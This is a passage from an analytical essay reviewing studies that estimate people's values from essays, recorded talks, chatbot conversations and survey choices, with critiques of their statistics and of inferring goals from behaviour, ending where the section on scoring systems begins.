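Some themes matched the questionnaire as one would expect. People who wrote about religion tended to rate tradition higher and self-direction lower. But most of the links were correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2, and half of the themes, including work, had no correlation as strong as 0.1 with any of Schwartz's ten values.

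Boyd and colleagues blame the questionnaire, citing a participant who wrote about treating people morally, earning money honestly and staying positive, but whose questionnaire scores, they argue, show no strong or coherent values. Yet self-direction scored highest (0.88) and power scored far below everything else (−1.72). The participant's essay lists several things they care about but doesn't rank them, so an agent that had to trade one off against another would learn more from the scores.

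Their better argument is that people's essays about their values predicted what they wrote about their week more accurately than the questionnaire did. However, some words, such as "church" and "child", count towards both a values theme and a behaviour theme, so a churchgoer who mentions church in both essays helps to create the link. The result shows that one essay predicts another by the same person, which is weaker evidence than showing that it predicts what the person does.

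In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from Schwartz's theory instead and compiled more than 1,000 words that refer to his ten values. They refined and tested the dictionary on 526 million words by 182,197 people, including Facebook updates, blog posts and books. For seven of the ten values, word counts correlated with people's own reports at between 0.1 and 0.4, which means the counts account for 1% to 16% of the differences between people in those reports.

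Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, use an invented diary entry to show how word counts go wrong. A pupil finds some money, hands it to a police officer, and mentions a friendly classmate whose goal is to become a pilot. Matching the entry's words to a dictionary links the pupil to power ("money"), self-direction ("goal") and benevolence ("friendly"), even though the pupil gave the money away and the goal is the classmate's.

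Ye and colleagues' own method uses one language model to break a text into short statements about its author and another to judge whether each statement supports or opposes a value. On 791 blogs, its scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated with the dictionary's at only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues count these correlations in their method's favour because they are positive, as the theory predicts. But correlations this close to zero mean that at least one of the two methods must be measuring the bloggers' values badly. We can't tell which, because the bloggers hadn't filled in a questionnaire.

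### A thousand recorded talks

To test estimates against people's own answers, researchers need texts and questionnaires from the same people. Zenimoto and Higashinaka (2026), in *個人の価値観を理解するための語り音声データの収集と分析* (roughly, "Collecting and analysing spoken narratives to understand personal values"), collected both from 100 native speakers of Japanese. Each person recorded ten unscripted talks of three to five minutes, about 40 minutes in total. Half the speakers talked about Schwartz's ten values, one per talk, after reading a definition of each. The others chose their own topics, such as freedom, love or family. Everyone then filled in the PVQ-RR.

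One speaker opened a talk by calling power very important and explained that people who hold power have governed society since ancient times. This person's questionnaire score for power was −1.83, the lowest of their ten values. They were evidently describing power's role in history rather than a personal desire for it.

The researchers gave transcripts of all ten talks to a language model, Qwen3-14B, and asked it, for each of the 45 pairs of values, which one the speaker ranks higher or whether the two are equal. As a baseline that didn't use the talks, they averaged the scores of 90 speakers and assumed that the other ten would order each pair the same way.

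That baseline is often right. For example, hedonism came above power for 95 of the 100 speakers. Zenimoto and Higashinaka therefore scored both methods by balanced accuracy. With three possible answers, a system that always picks the same one scores 0.33 on this measure.

The model scored 0.393 and the baseline 0.336. If the model never answered "equal", choosing between the two values by coin toss would score 0.333, and a score of 0.393 would mean choosing the right value about 59% of the time.

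The model scored barely higher for speakers who had discussed the values themselves (0.400) than for speakers who had chosen their own topics (0.395). This may be because people asked to discuss a value give their views on it as a subject without revealing what they would sacrifice for it, as the talk about power suggests.

Scores for single pairs ranged from 0.28 to 0.63, but these are unreliable. The highest was for hedonism and power, where only five speakers departed from the usual order, so one or two lucky guesses could change the score a lot. Two of the lowest were for benevolence versus universalism and for conformity versus tradition. The values in each of these pairs are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so getting their order wrong matters less.

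Qwen3-14B is a small model from 2025, and Zenimoto and Higashinaka hadn't trained it for this task, so its low score is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do. They plan to try larger models and to give the model information about which values people generally rank high. That information could make more of its answers correct without making it better at interpreting anyone's talks.

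### A month with a chatbot

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, used a stronger model and more natural conversations. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with Day, a chatbot that acted as a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days, on topics such as work, exams, food and games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then used each person's chats to predict their answers to all 57 items of the PVQ-RR, with reasons. The participants had answered the same items themselves.

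The model's ratings matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. These figures seem to measure agreement on single questionnaire answers, although Yun and colleagues describe them as agreement on values. The percentages for the separate values are all multiples of 1/63, which fits three answers per value from 21 people, one more person than the study describes.

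If the model and the participants had both picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random, their answers would have been identical 17% of the time and within one point of each other 44% of the time. The model clearly did better than that. A system that always answered 4 would be harder to beat, because it would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

The results for individual values show why it matters. The last column of the table gives weighted kappa, which here penalises each error by the square of its size, so missing by two points counts four times as much as missing by one. A system that gives everyone the same estimate has a weighted kappa of 0.

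| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction–thought, the model's estimates were within one point of people's own answers three quarters of the time, but its kappa is almost zero. Presumably nearly everyone said that forming their own opinions mattered to them, so the model could guess that without being able to tell who cared more. For humility, its estimates were within one point less often, but it was far better at telling who cared more. The average kappa across all nineteen values is about 0.25.

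### Why the average person is a good guess

Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's value scores and people's own. This is higher than 0.25 but not necessarily a better result, because people tend to order their values in similar ways, so an estimate copied from the population average will correlate with almost anyone's answers. The table shows this with invented rankings of six values, where 1 is the most important.

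| Value | Population average | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-direction | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Achievement | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Tradition | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Power | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation for six values is 1 minus 1/35 of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Farid's ranks differ from the average ranking by 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 0. The squares add up to 14, so his correlation with the average is 0.60. Grace's squares add up to 12, which gives 0.66. But the correlation between Farid and Grace is −0.09, so their priorities are almost unrelated. A system that gave both of them the average ranking would look moderately accurate, even though it would put self-direction above security for Farid, who cares about security most.

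The Japanese speakers' scores show how large this effect can be with real people. Their averages ranged from 1.09 for hedonism to −1.18 for power. From these averages and the published spread around each, we can calculate that differences between the ten averages account for about 40% of the variation in all 1,000 scores (ten values for each of 100 people). So if someone had given every speaker these ten averages as estimates, without listening to them, the estimates would have correlated with the real scores at about 0.63, the square root of 0.40.

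This is higher than the 0.58 from the chat study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on ranks of nineteen values, the other is based on raw scores for ten, and the participants came from different populations. Yun and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated a correlation for each person or pooled everyone's scores. Either way, population averages alone could plausibly produce a correlation of that size.

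Average answers probably don't account for everything the model got right. If it had given everyone average answers, its kappas would all be close to 0, and several are well above that. Some of this agreement may still come from general knowledge, since each kappa seems to pool three items, and knowing that people usually rate one item higher than another raises a pooled kappa. The chats probably contributed something, but less than a correlation of 0.58 suggests. The model also tended, for example, to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, which may reflect its training data more than these participants.

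Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a language model and then fill in a standard questionnaire on five broad personality traits. Correlations between the model's estimates and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The 0.58 equals the figure for values but is more impressive, because the researchers calculated each correlation across people for a single trait, and a system that described everyone as average would have got no credit. Their model's task was easier, though, because they wrote questions to bring out each trait, whereas Day's users talked about whatever they liked.

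Researchers could remove the problem by subtracting the population average for each value from both the estimates and the questionnaire scores. The comparison would then test whether the system correctly estimates that Farid cares about security more than most people do.

### When a topic never comes up

One questionnaire item in the chat study describes a person who finds it important that their country is secure and stable. A doctoral student had rated this item 5 out of 6. Answering on his behalf, the model rated it 2 and explained that this was "not really something I think about". He and Day had never discussed the subject, and the model rated the item as if he were indifferent to it.

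When the student read the explanation, he accepted it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment. He may also have learned something about himself, since people can rate national security highly on a form and rarely think about it. But people in a stable country seldom need to think about its stability, and they might care a great deal if they lost it.

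On the same item, the model gave a history graduate 5, which matched his own answer, although he hadn't discussed national security either. It based the rating on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed by how precise the answer was. Drawing on related interests is better than treating silence as indifference, but the reasoning is loose enough to support several different ratings. The model used similar reasoning to infer that another participant didn't care about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He called the argument "super forced", and had rated wealth 5 himself.

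Ye and colleagues are more cautious about values a person hasn't mentioned. Their method scores each statement only for the values it is relevant to and leaves the others unscored. If an agent has to act without a score, the population average is a more sensible starting point than 2 out of 6. Using the average is a problem in a test, because it can be mistaken for knowledge of the individual, but it is a reasonable guess about someone who hasn't mentioned a subject. The agent should keep track of which estimates are guesses like this, so that it can ask about them.

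If people, like the student, revise their answers after reading the model's reasons, their new answers will agree with the model better whether or not it was right. To separate learning from persuasion, researchers could write equally fluent explanations for randomly chosen scores. If people accepted these about as often as the real explanations, their acceptance of the real ones would be very little evidence that the model was right.

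### Agreeing with a description of oneself

In *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) had 35 people talk with an android about their hobbies. GPT-4 estimated each person's values from the reasons they gave for liking or disliking things. The android then told people what they seemed to value and asked whether it was right. They agreed with 78% of these statements, compared with 61% in another conversation where the android named values at random.

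The difference suggests that the estimates contained some information. But people also accepted most of the random statements. This isn't surprising, since most people consider most values important and it is polite to agree. In a sample conversation, one person agreed that they valued independence and excitement, then a moment later agreed that they "more or less" valued conservation, which is opposite both on Schwartz's circle.

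Participants also rated the ten values from 1 to 7. The researchers converted these ratings and the system's estimates into shares of a total, and found that the two typically differed by 8.5 percentage points. Giving every value an equal share of 10% would almost certainly have been more accurate, because even someone who rated five values 1 and five values 7 would be only 7.5 points away from equal shares on the same measure. People still agreed with nearly four fifths of what the android told them, which was based on these estimates.

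We should therefore be careful with the many enthusiastic reactions in the chat study. Thirteen of the 20 participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions in each participant's place, such as what love means to them, and asked participants to rate how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. On questions that the participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, answers based only on their nineteen questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, and answers based on random values averaged 3.70. When the researchers told the model to take the opposite view from the participant, the average fell to 2.27.

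A month of conversation was therefore only slightly more useful than nineteen numbers. Some of that improvement may have come from style, because participants judged whether an answer sounded like them as well as whether they agreed with it. One recognised her own phrases, and another was pleased to find a mention of national parks. An agent that writes emails needs to sound like its user, but it can do that without being able to predict the user's choices.

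In a more direct comparison, participants saw two charts of their values without knowing that one came from their questionnaire and the other from the model. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. This is some evidence that the questionnaire described them better, though they may have recognised answers they had given earlier. Several who preferred the questionnaire chart said that Day had seen only part of their lives.

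Many participants were uneasy as well as impressed. One said she felt exposed when she saw a map of the topics she had discussed, and another said Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. Seventeen of the 20 worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer them. A company wouldn't need very accurate estimates to do this if people readily accept what a machine tells them about themselves.

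### Errors in the questionnaire

Five participants preferred the model's chart, and some of their reasons cast doubt on the questionnaire. One realised she had misread several questions. Another, who is Korean, said Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. Centring the scores doesn't correct for this tendency, because someone who answers only 3 or 4 will still seem to have weaker priorities than someone who uses the whole scale.

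The wording of an item can also skew answers. A student of Korean literature, who wanted society to be energetic, hesitated over the item about a secure and stable country because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Her answer may reflect the item's associations with American politics more than how much she values safety.

People may also describe the person they would like to be. Podolskiy points out in *Measurement of individual values* that values are socially desirable, which encourages people to rate all of them highly and to present themselves as good. Centring helps if they exaggerate every value equally, but not if they exaggerate kindness and play down wealth. Forcing people to choose between values would stop them from rating everything highly, but Podolskiy notes that it could impose an order on values that matter equally to them.

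The doctoral student thought something like this had happened to him. He said he had told himself a story about why he was doing a PhD, but that a wish to be rich "leaks through" in his chats. If he was right, the model's estimate could be more accurate than his own answer and still count as an error. But he said this after reading the model's reasoning, so we can't be sure he would have reached the same view without it.

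Even honest and careful answers contain some random error, which limits how well any estimate can match them. In the chat study, the participants' answers had a median reliability of 0.72, measured by Cronbach's alpha. At that reliability, a perfect estimate of people's true values would correlate with their scores at no more than the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. For self-direction–thought, alpha was only 0.18, which puts the limit near 0.42. This low reliability may partly explain why the model failed to tell people apart on that value.

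The model's answers had a median alpha of 0.78, slightly more consistent than the participants'. Yun and colleagues suggest that, for roughly half of the values, conversations can produce estimates about as consistent as a validated survey's. But answers that all rest on the same mistaken impression of someone will also be consistent. The model's answers about face, the wish to protect one's public image, had an alpha of 0.78, yet they agreed with the participants' answers hardly better than chance. It gave one woman 6 for wanting to avoid shame because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist. She had given herself 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

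Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation "inherently circular", because nobody can observe personality directly and the standard questionnaire is also a self-report. Values have the same problem, but "circular" is a little too strong. A person's chats about work and their ratings of 57 short descriptions could easily have disagreed, so agreement is evidence that both reflect something about the person. If they disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong.

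Evidence of what people do might settle some of these disagreements. Boyd and colleagues complain that studies of values and behaviour mostly compare one self-report with another. One questionnaire they cite represents stimulation with the behaviour "change plans spontaneously", which nearly restates the value. Purchases or records of how people spend their time would be more independent evidence.

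Behaviour can be ambiguous as well. A historian in the chat study rated caring for nature 5, while the model gave it 2. She thought the lower score was fair in a way, because she cares about nature a lot but does little to help it. She may value nature less than she believes, or she may lack the time or money to act on that value. If her agent relied only on her past behaviour, it would never offer her the green tariff she might gladly accept.

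## Estimating priorities from choices and stated reasons

A fuller record of what the historian does wouldn't settle how much she values nature. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out that person's goals without assuming something about how they choose.

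One model splits a person into goals and a planner. The goals are a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns those goals into actions, and it includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes. Other people see only the actions, which could come from many combinations of goals and planner.

One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

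We could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. But we would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and doesn't make systematic mistakes.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. Watching for longer can't add anything.
2. Any goals fit that behaviour if they come with the right planner. A planner that ignores goals and always produces the behaviour in question will do.
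3. The behaviour therefore rules out no goals at all.
4. When many explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Here that means the combination of goals and planner with the shortest computer program.
5. Some absurd combinations are among the simplest, and the opposite of a person's real goals is about as simple as the real ones.
6. So the observer needs a further assumption about what people want or how they choose, and can't get it from the behaviour.

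To see why simplicity fails, suppose Marta, who complained about her power company, renews her contract every year. The table gives five explanations.

| Marta's goal | Marta's planner |
|---|---|
| To run her own affairs | Puts off paperwork and misses the deadline for switching |
| Nothing | Produces Marta's usual behaviour whatever the goal |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
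| To avoid exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To have others run her affairs | Reverses the goal, then puts off paperwork and misses the deadline |

All five explanations predict the same renewals. It is absurd to think that Marta wants nothing, or that her only goal is to do, or to avoid, whatever she does. But each of these three explanations needs only a few lines beyond a program that reproduces her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter, because every one has to include such a program. The last row reverses the goal in the first row and has the planner reverse it back, which also adds only a few lines.

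Most people would accept the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full version of that row would need a longer program, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects Marta in each situation. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of someone would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

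This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes the right explanation in one character. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity wouldn't be enough to identify a person's goals, because the opposite goals would still be about equally simple.

Wrongly guessing a person's goals could have serious consequences. Whatever an agent does, there are some goals that fit the person's behaviour and by which the agent's conduct would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

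People still judge one another's goals constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, most of us would assume that Marta doesn't enjoy price rises.

### Assumptions about how people choose

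People's choices can fail to reveal their goals, even when they choose well. Many researchers assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, people make random mistakes but are more likely to pick better options.

Suppose Marta would choose a one-year contract over a three-year one 80% of the time. If we give the one-year contract a value of ln 0.8 (−0.22) and the three-year contract a value of ln 0.2 (−1.61), the formula returns exactly 80% and 20%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that values assigned this way always fit the data perfectly. But the numbers mix what a person gets from an option now with what they expect to follow from it. Marta might dislike short contracts and choose one only because she expects lower prices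 next year. If prices stopped falling, an agent that mistook these numbers for her tastes would keep choosing short contracts for her.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a fact about the model, which no better estimation method can remove. Experiments can help, because researchers can change what follows from each option and see whether people choose differently. If Marta still prefers short contracts when prices can't change, she probably likes them for their own sake. This inference assumes that she chooses well, because if she has unknown biases, no range of situations is enough to identify her preferences.

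If researchers assume one part of the explanation for someone's choices, they can often infer another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, then estimated what they believed about their own serves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to choose well. If we know only that its average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which action it prefers in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If we assume Boltzmann rationality instead, we can bound the error in our estimate of its goals.

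The same paper accepts that Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what is best for them. Boltzmann rationality also treats mistakes as random, but many aren't. If Marta forgets the deadline every year, a method that assumes mistakes are random will wrongly infer that she is loyal to the company.

### Writing as behaviour

Writing a message is a behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to text as well. To infer Marta's values from her messages, a reader has to assume something about how she turns values into words. Every message she ever writes could fit three explanations: she loves nature and writes sincerely, she wants the approval of friends who love nature, or she can't stand nature and praises it ironically.

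Readers normally assume that people mean what they write unless something suggests otherwise. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from the reader rather than the text. Two readers could understand every word of Marta's message in the same way and still infer different values, because one thinks people are usually frank with friends and the other thinks they show off. Questionnaires depend on a similar assumption, since ticking a box is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

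Estimating values from text may still work despite this result. Language models have probably learned many of the assumptions people share about one another, because people constantly explain each other's behaviour in the texts these models learn from. But a model's estimate is only as good as those assumptions, and collecting more of Marta's messages won't correct them.

### Reasons as evidence of values

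In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) respond to this problem by asking people to explain their choices. A written reason is also behaviour, so collecting reasons isn't enough to avoid the result. The method also needs an assumption that connects reasons to values.

Liscio and colleagues take their account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out Scheffler's four conditions. Someone who values opera believes that opera is good, tends to feel certain emotions about it, feels that those emotions are appropriate, and tends to treat facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do. Liscio and colleagues rely on the last condition. They argue that if a person chose by weighing values,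 those values should appear in the person's explanation of the choice.

That goes further than Scheffler's condition, which is about how people deliberate, not what they write afterwards. A person may weigh four considerations and write down only the easiest to explain. In Kubala's main example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but during a tournament in Munich he starts watching matches, planning around them and caring who wins. He still says no when asked whether football is worthwhile. Kubala concludes that people can value something without believing it valuable. If so, they may also leave out of their explanations values they don't think deserve a mention.

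Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop moral foundations theory, raises a more basic doubt in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, like a lawyer building a case. He describes an experiment in which people received electric shocks after taking a fake pill that they were told would cause the same symptoms as a shock. They tolerated four times as much shock as people who hadn't taken the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said they had blamed the pill. Others made up explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

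Haidt thinks people explain their choices with ready-made reasons from their culture. Americans, for example, often explain their votes and charitable gifts by self-interest, even when they seem to have acted against it. If he is right, a written reason may be better evidence of what sounds acceptable in someone's community than of what motivated them.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found something similar with a paper survey of moral opinions. They used a magic trick to reverse some of participants' answers, then asked them to discuss what they had apparently written. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

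However, Haidt calls his model a plausible alternative, not an established fact. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replies that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgment, and that automatic judgments may themselves result from earlier reasoning. There is also good evidence that people often know why they chose something. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. For homes, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, compared with 0.57 for films.

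About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice and could earn money for accuracy. So participants probably knew something about their reasons that they couldn't have inferred from their choices alone.

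Choosing an energy policy is probably more like choosing a home than reacting to a taboo. But Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of the attributes, which the participants had just used 100 times. A survey that asks people to explain one decision in their own words gives them much less help.

Liscio and colleagues largely set Haidt's objection aside, saying they treat valuing as deliberation to support public participation and make it more legitimate. That is a fair reply for a council, which can respond to the reasons residents are willing to defend, even if something else first motivated them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also accept that explicit values may simplify how people judge, because an artificial agent needs something it can compute with. But to predict Marta's next choice, a personal agent needs to know what actually motivates her.

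### The energy survey

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held an online consultation to get its citizens' help in drawing up an energy policy, and 1,376 people took part. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option. The consultation collected 3,229 of these explanations, or motivations, from 876 people. Participants explained their choices after making them, and Haidt expects people in that situation to argue like lawyers.

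Four annotators read the motivations, marked words related to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking clear charge), cooperation, and self-determination. They dropped values such as equality and trust, so someone who cared most about sharing costs fairly would get a ranking without that value. The labels may also be unreliable, since five students who labelled 50 of the survey's texts for the SEAT study agreed on values hardly better than chance.

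### From points to a ranking

To estimate values from points, the researchers built a matrix showing which values are relevant to which options. An entry is 1 if at least 20 motivations for the option, across all participants, mentioned the value, and 0 otherwise. Every participant starts with the same matrix. The table shows it with the points from Liscio and colleagues' worked example.

| Option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
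|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The market decides | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The region stores energy for the country | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. The region becomes a major supplier | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
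| **Score** | | **100** | **70** | **60** | **80** | **30** |

A value's score is the sum of the points for every option that has a 1 in that value's column. For nature, that is 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. Ordering the values by score gives the estimated ranking of cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination.

This method can't distinguish people who care about cost from people who don't. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every option, so it gets all of a person's points and comes first, or ties for first, however the person divides them.

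Suppose this participant explains the 30 points for the market option by writing that companies and villages should work together. An annotator marks cooperation. But the ranking puts cost-effectiveness above cooperation, and the motivation doesn't mention cost. One method resolves this conflict in favor of the motivation. It assumes that cost wasn't relevant to this person's view of the option and changes the option's 1 for cost-effectiveness to a 0. Cost-effectiveness drops from 100 to 70, so cooperation now comes first with 80, and cost-effectiveness ties with nature.

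The method only changes 1s to 0s. Suppose the participant instead explains the 20 points for large-scale generation by saying that residents should decide for themselves. The method removes cost-effectiveness and nature for that option because both rank above self-determination. But self-determination has a 0 there, so it doesn't get the 20 points, and the value the person named stays last with 30. People with unusual reasons for a choice therefore benefit least from explaining it.

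### Comparing the methods

Liscio and colleagues tested five methods and a combination of three of them. The table shows how each uses the motivations and how its rankings compared with rankings based on choices alone.

| Method | Use of motivations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | None | Baseline |
| Motivations alone | Counts mentions of each value and ignores the points | Much closer to human judgments |
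| Tie-breaking | Puts a mentioned value above an unmentioned one if their scores are equal | Rankings barely changed |
| Motivations over choices | Removes higher-ranked values that the motivation for an option doesn't mention | Much closer to human judgments |
| Motivations against each other | Removes a value from one option if the person mentioned it only for another | Slightly further from human judgments |
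| Combination | Compares motivations with each other, then with choices, then breaks ties | Closest to human judgments |

The worked example shows why comparing motivations with each other can have so little effect. If the participant cites leadership for the first option and self-determination for the second, the method removes self-determination from the first and leadership from the second. Leadership falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, so the ranking does not change.

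Two evaluators familiar with the survey and with values read participants' points and motivations. They didn't know how the methods worked or what rankings the methods had produced. For up to four pairs of values per participant, they judged which value mattered more to that person, said that both mattered equally, or answered "I do not know". The researchers drew the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods differed, so the results don't show how well the methods do on pairs where they all agree.

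The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281, leaving 766. Both evaluators judged 269 comparisons and agreed on only 122 (45%). Their kappa was 0.247, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement. With three possible answers, two people who use each answer at the same rate as each other will agree by chance at least a third of the time. The evaluators therefore seem to have used the answers at different rates, and one may have called two values equal more often.

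On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combination of choices and stated reasons matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Choices alone therefore matched them at most 38% of the time, little better than picking one of the three answers at random.

This is good evidence that a method using motivations comes closer to a human reader's judgment. It is much weaker evidence that the points add anything, because motivations alone did almost as well as the combination. The researchers also tried the combined steps in two orders and kept the one that matched the evaluators better, which could explain some of the combination's small lead. They say other data would have to confirm it.

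The result also does not show that the rankings are right. Only the motivations named values, so an evaluator asked whether someone puts nature above leadership would naturally look to them for the answer. A method that counts the values in the same motivations is likely to give similar answers, whether or not those values drove the participant's choices. Excluding the 147 comparisons on which the evaluators disagreed also removed the cases where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

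The evaluators' judgments were also interpretations, and no participant checked them. In Morris and colleagues' study, observers who saw all 100 of a person's choices still described them less accurately than that person did. Liscio and colleagues agree that consulting the participants would have been the most effective test.

A council's choice of method affects what it concludes about its residents' values. On average, leadership ranks last when values are estimated from choices alone and first when they are estimated from motivations alone. One reason may be the wording of the options. Annotators marked leadership 458 times, 349 of them for the option in which the municipality takes the lead. They marked self-determination 391 times, 305 of them for the option in which residents do it themselves. Some participants may have been restating the option they had chosen, which would add little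 to what the council could learn from the points.

### Asking people about conflicts

If a person's choices and stated reasons point to different values, a system could ask the person about it. Liscio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. In the first, the software has misread the person's reasons, and the person can correct it. In the second, the person did choose one thing and argue for another, and can reconsider the choice or add to their reasons.

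A council can't question everyone, so the researchers proposed starting with the people whose choices and reasons conflict most. For each participant, the system ranks five values once from their choices and once from their reasons, then measures the distance between the two rankings. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put them in opposite orders, and 1 if only one of the rankings has them tied. The five values form ten pairs, so the distance runs from 0 to 20.

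The researchers tested this strategy in a simulation. They trained a small Dutch language model, RobBERT, to recognise the five values in motivations, starting with the labels for 10% of the participants available for training. In each of five rounds, they added the labels for the 39 remaining people with the largest conflicts and retrained the model. They compared this with choosing 39 people at random, and with choosing the 145 motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

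The strategy did not clearly beat either alternative. All three brought the model close to its best performance, an F1 of 0.64, once about 30% of the motivations were labeled. The estimated rankings also improved at similar rates under all three. With about 15% labeled, choosing the motivations with the least certain predictions gave slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

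The distance measure may be part of the problem. When someone writes few motivations, the ranking estimated from them consists mostly of ties. If all five values tie, that ranking is 10 points away from any ranking without ties, even though the person hasn't contradicted anything. The average distance across participants was 8.0, so people who had written little would have looked unusually conflicted. The strategy did pick people who had written fewer motivations than average, which gave the model less text to learn from in each round. A measure that counted only reversed pairs would be better at finding real conflicts.

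The simulation also couldn't show whether asking participants helps, because the researchers didn't ask them anything. When the strategy selected a participant, the researchers looked up the labels that annotators had already given. This tested a way of choosing training data, but couldn't show whether participants would have rejected the annotators' labels or changed their minds about the points.

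In a real conversation, the wording of the question would matter. The researchers propose asking participants whether the system has interpreted their motivations correctly, but people tend to accept what a machine tells them about themselves. They also mention the more neutral option of asking about the order of two values. Marta's agent could go further by offering her a choice between a green tariff from the company she complained about and an ordinary tariff from a rival at the same price. Her original message fits either choice, so her decision would help show whether nature or independence matters more to her here. The agent would still have to assume that she had read both offers and didn't just pick the familiar company.

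## Scoring a system when no label is the accepted answer

Researchers could score Marta's agent against her choice between the two tariffs or against readers' labels for her message, and the same agent could do well on one and badly on the other. Even researchers who use only readers' labels can get very different scores from the same predictions.

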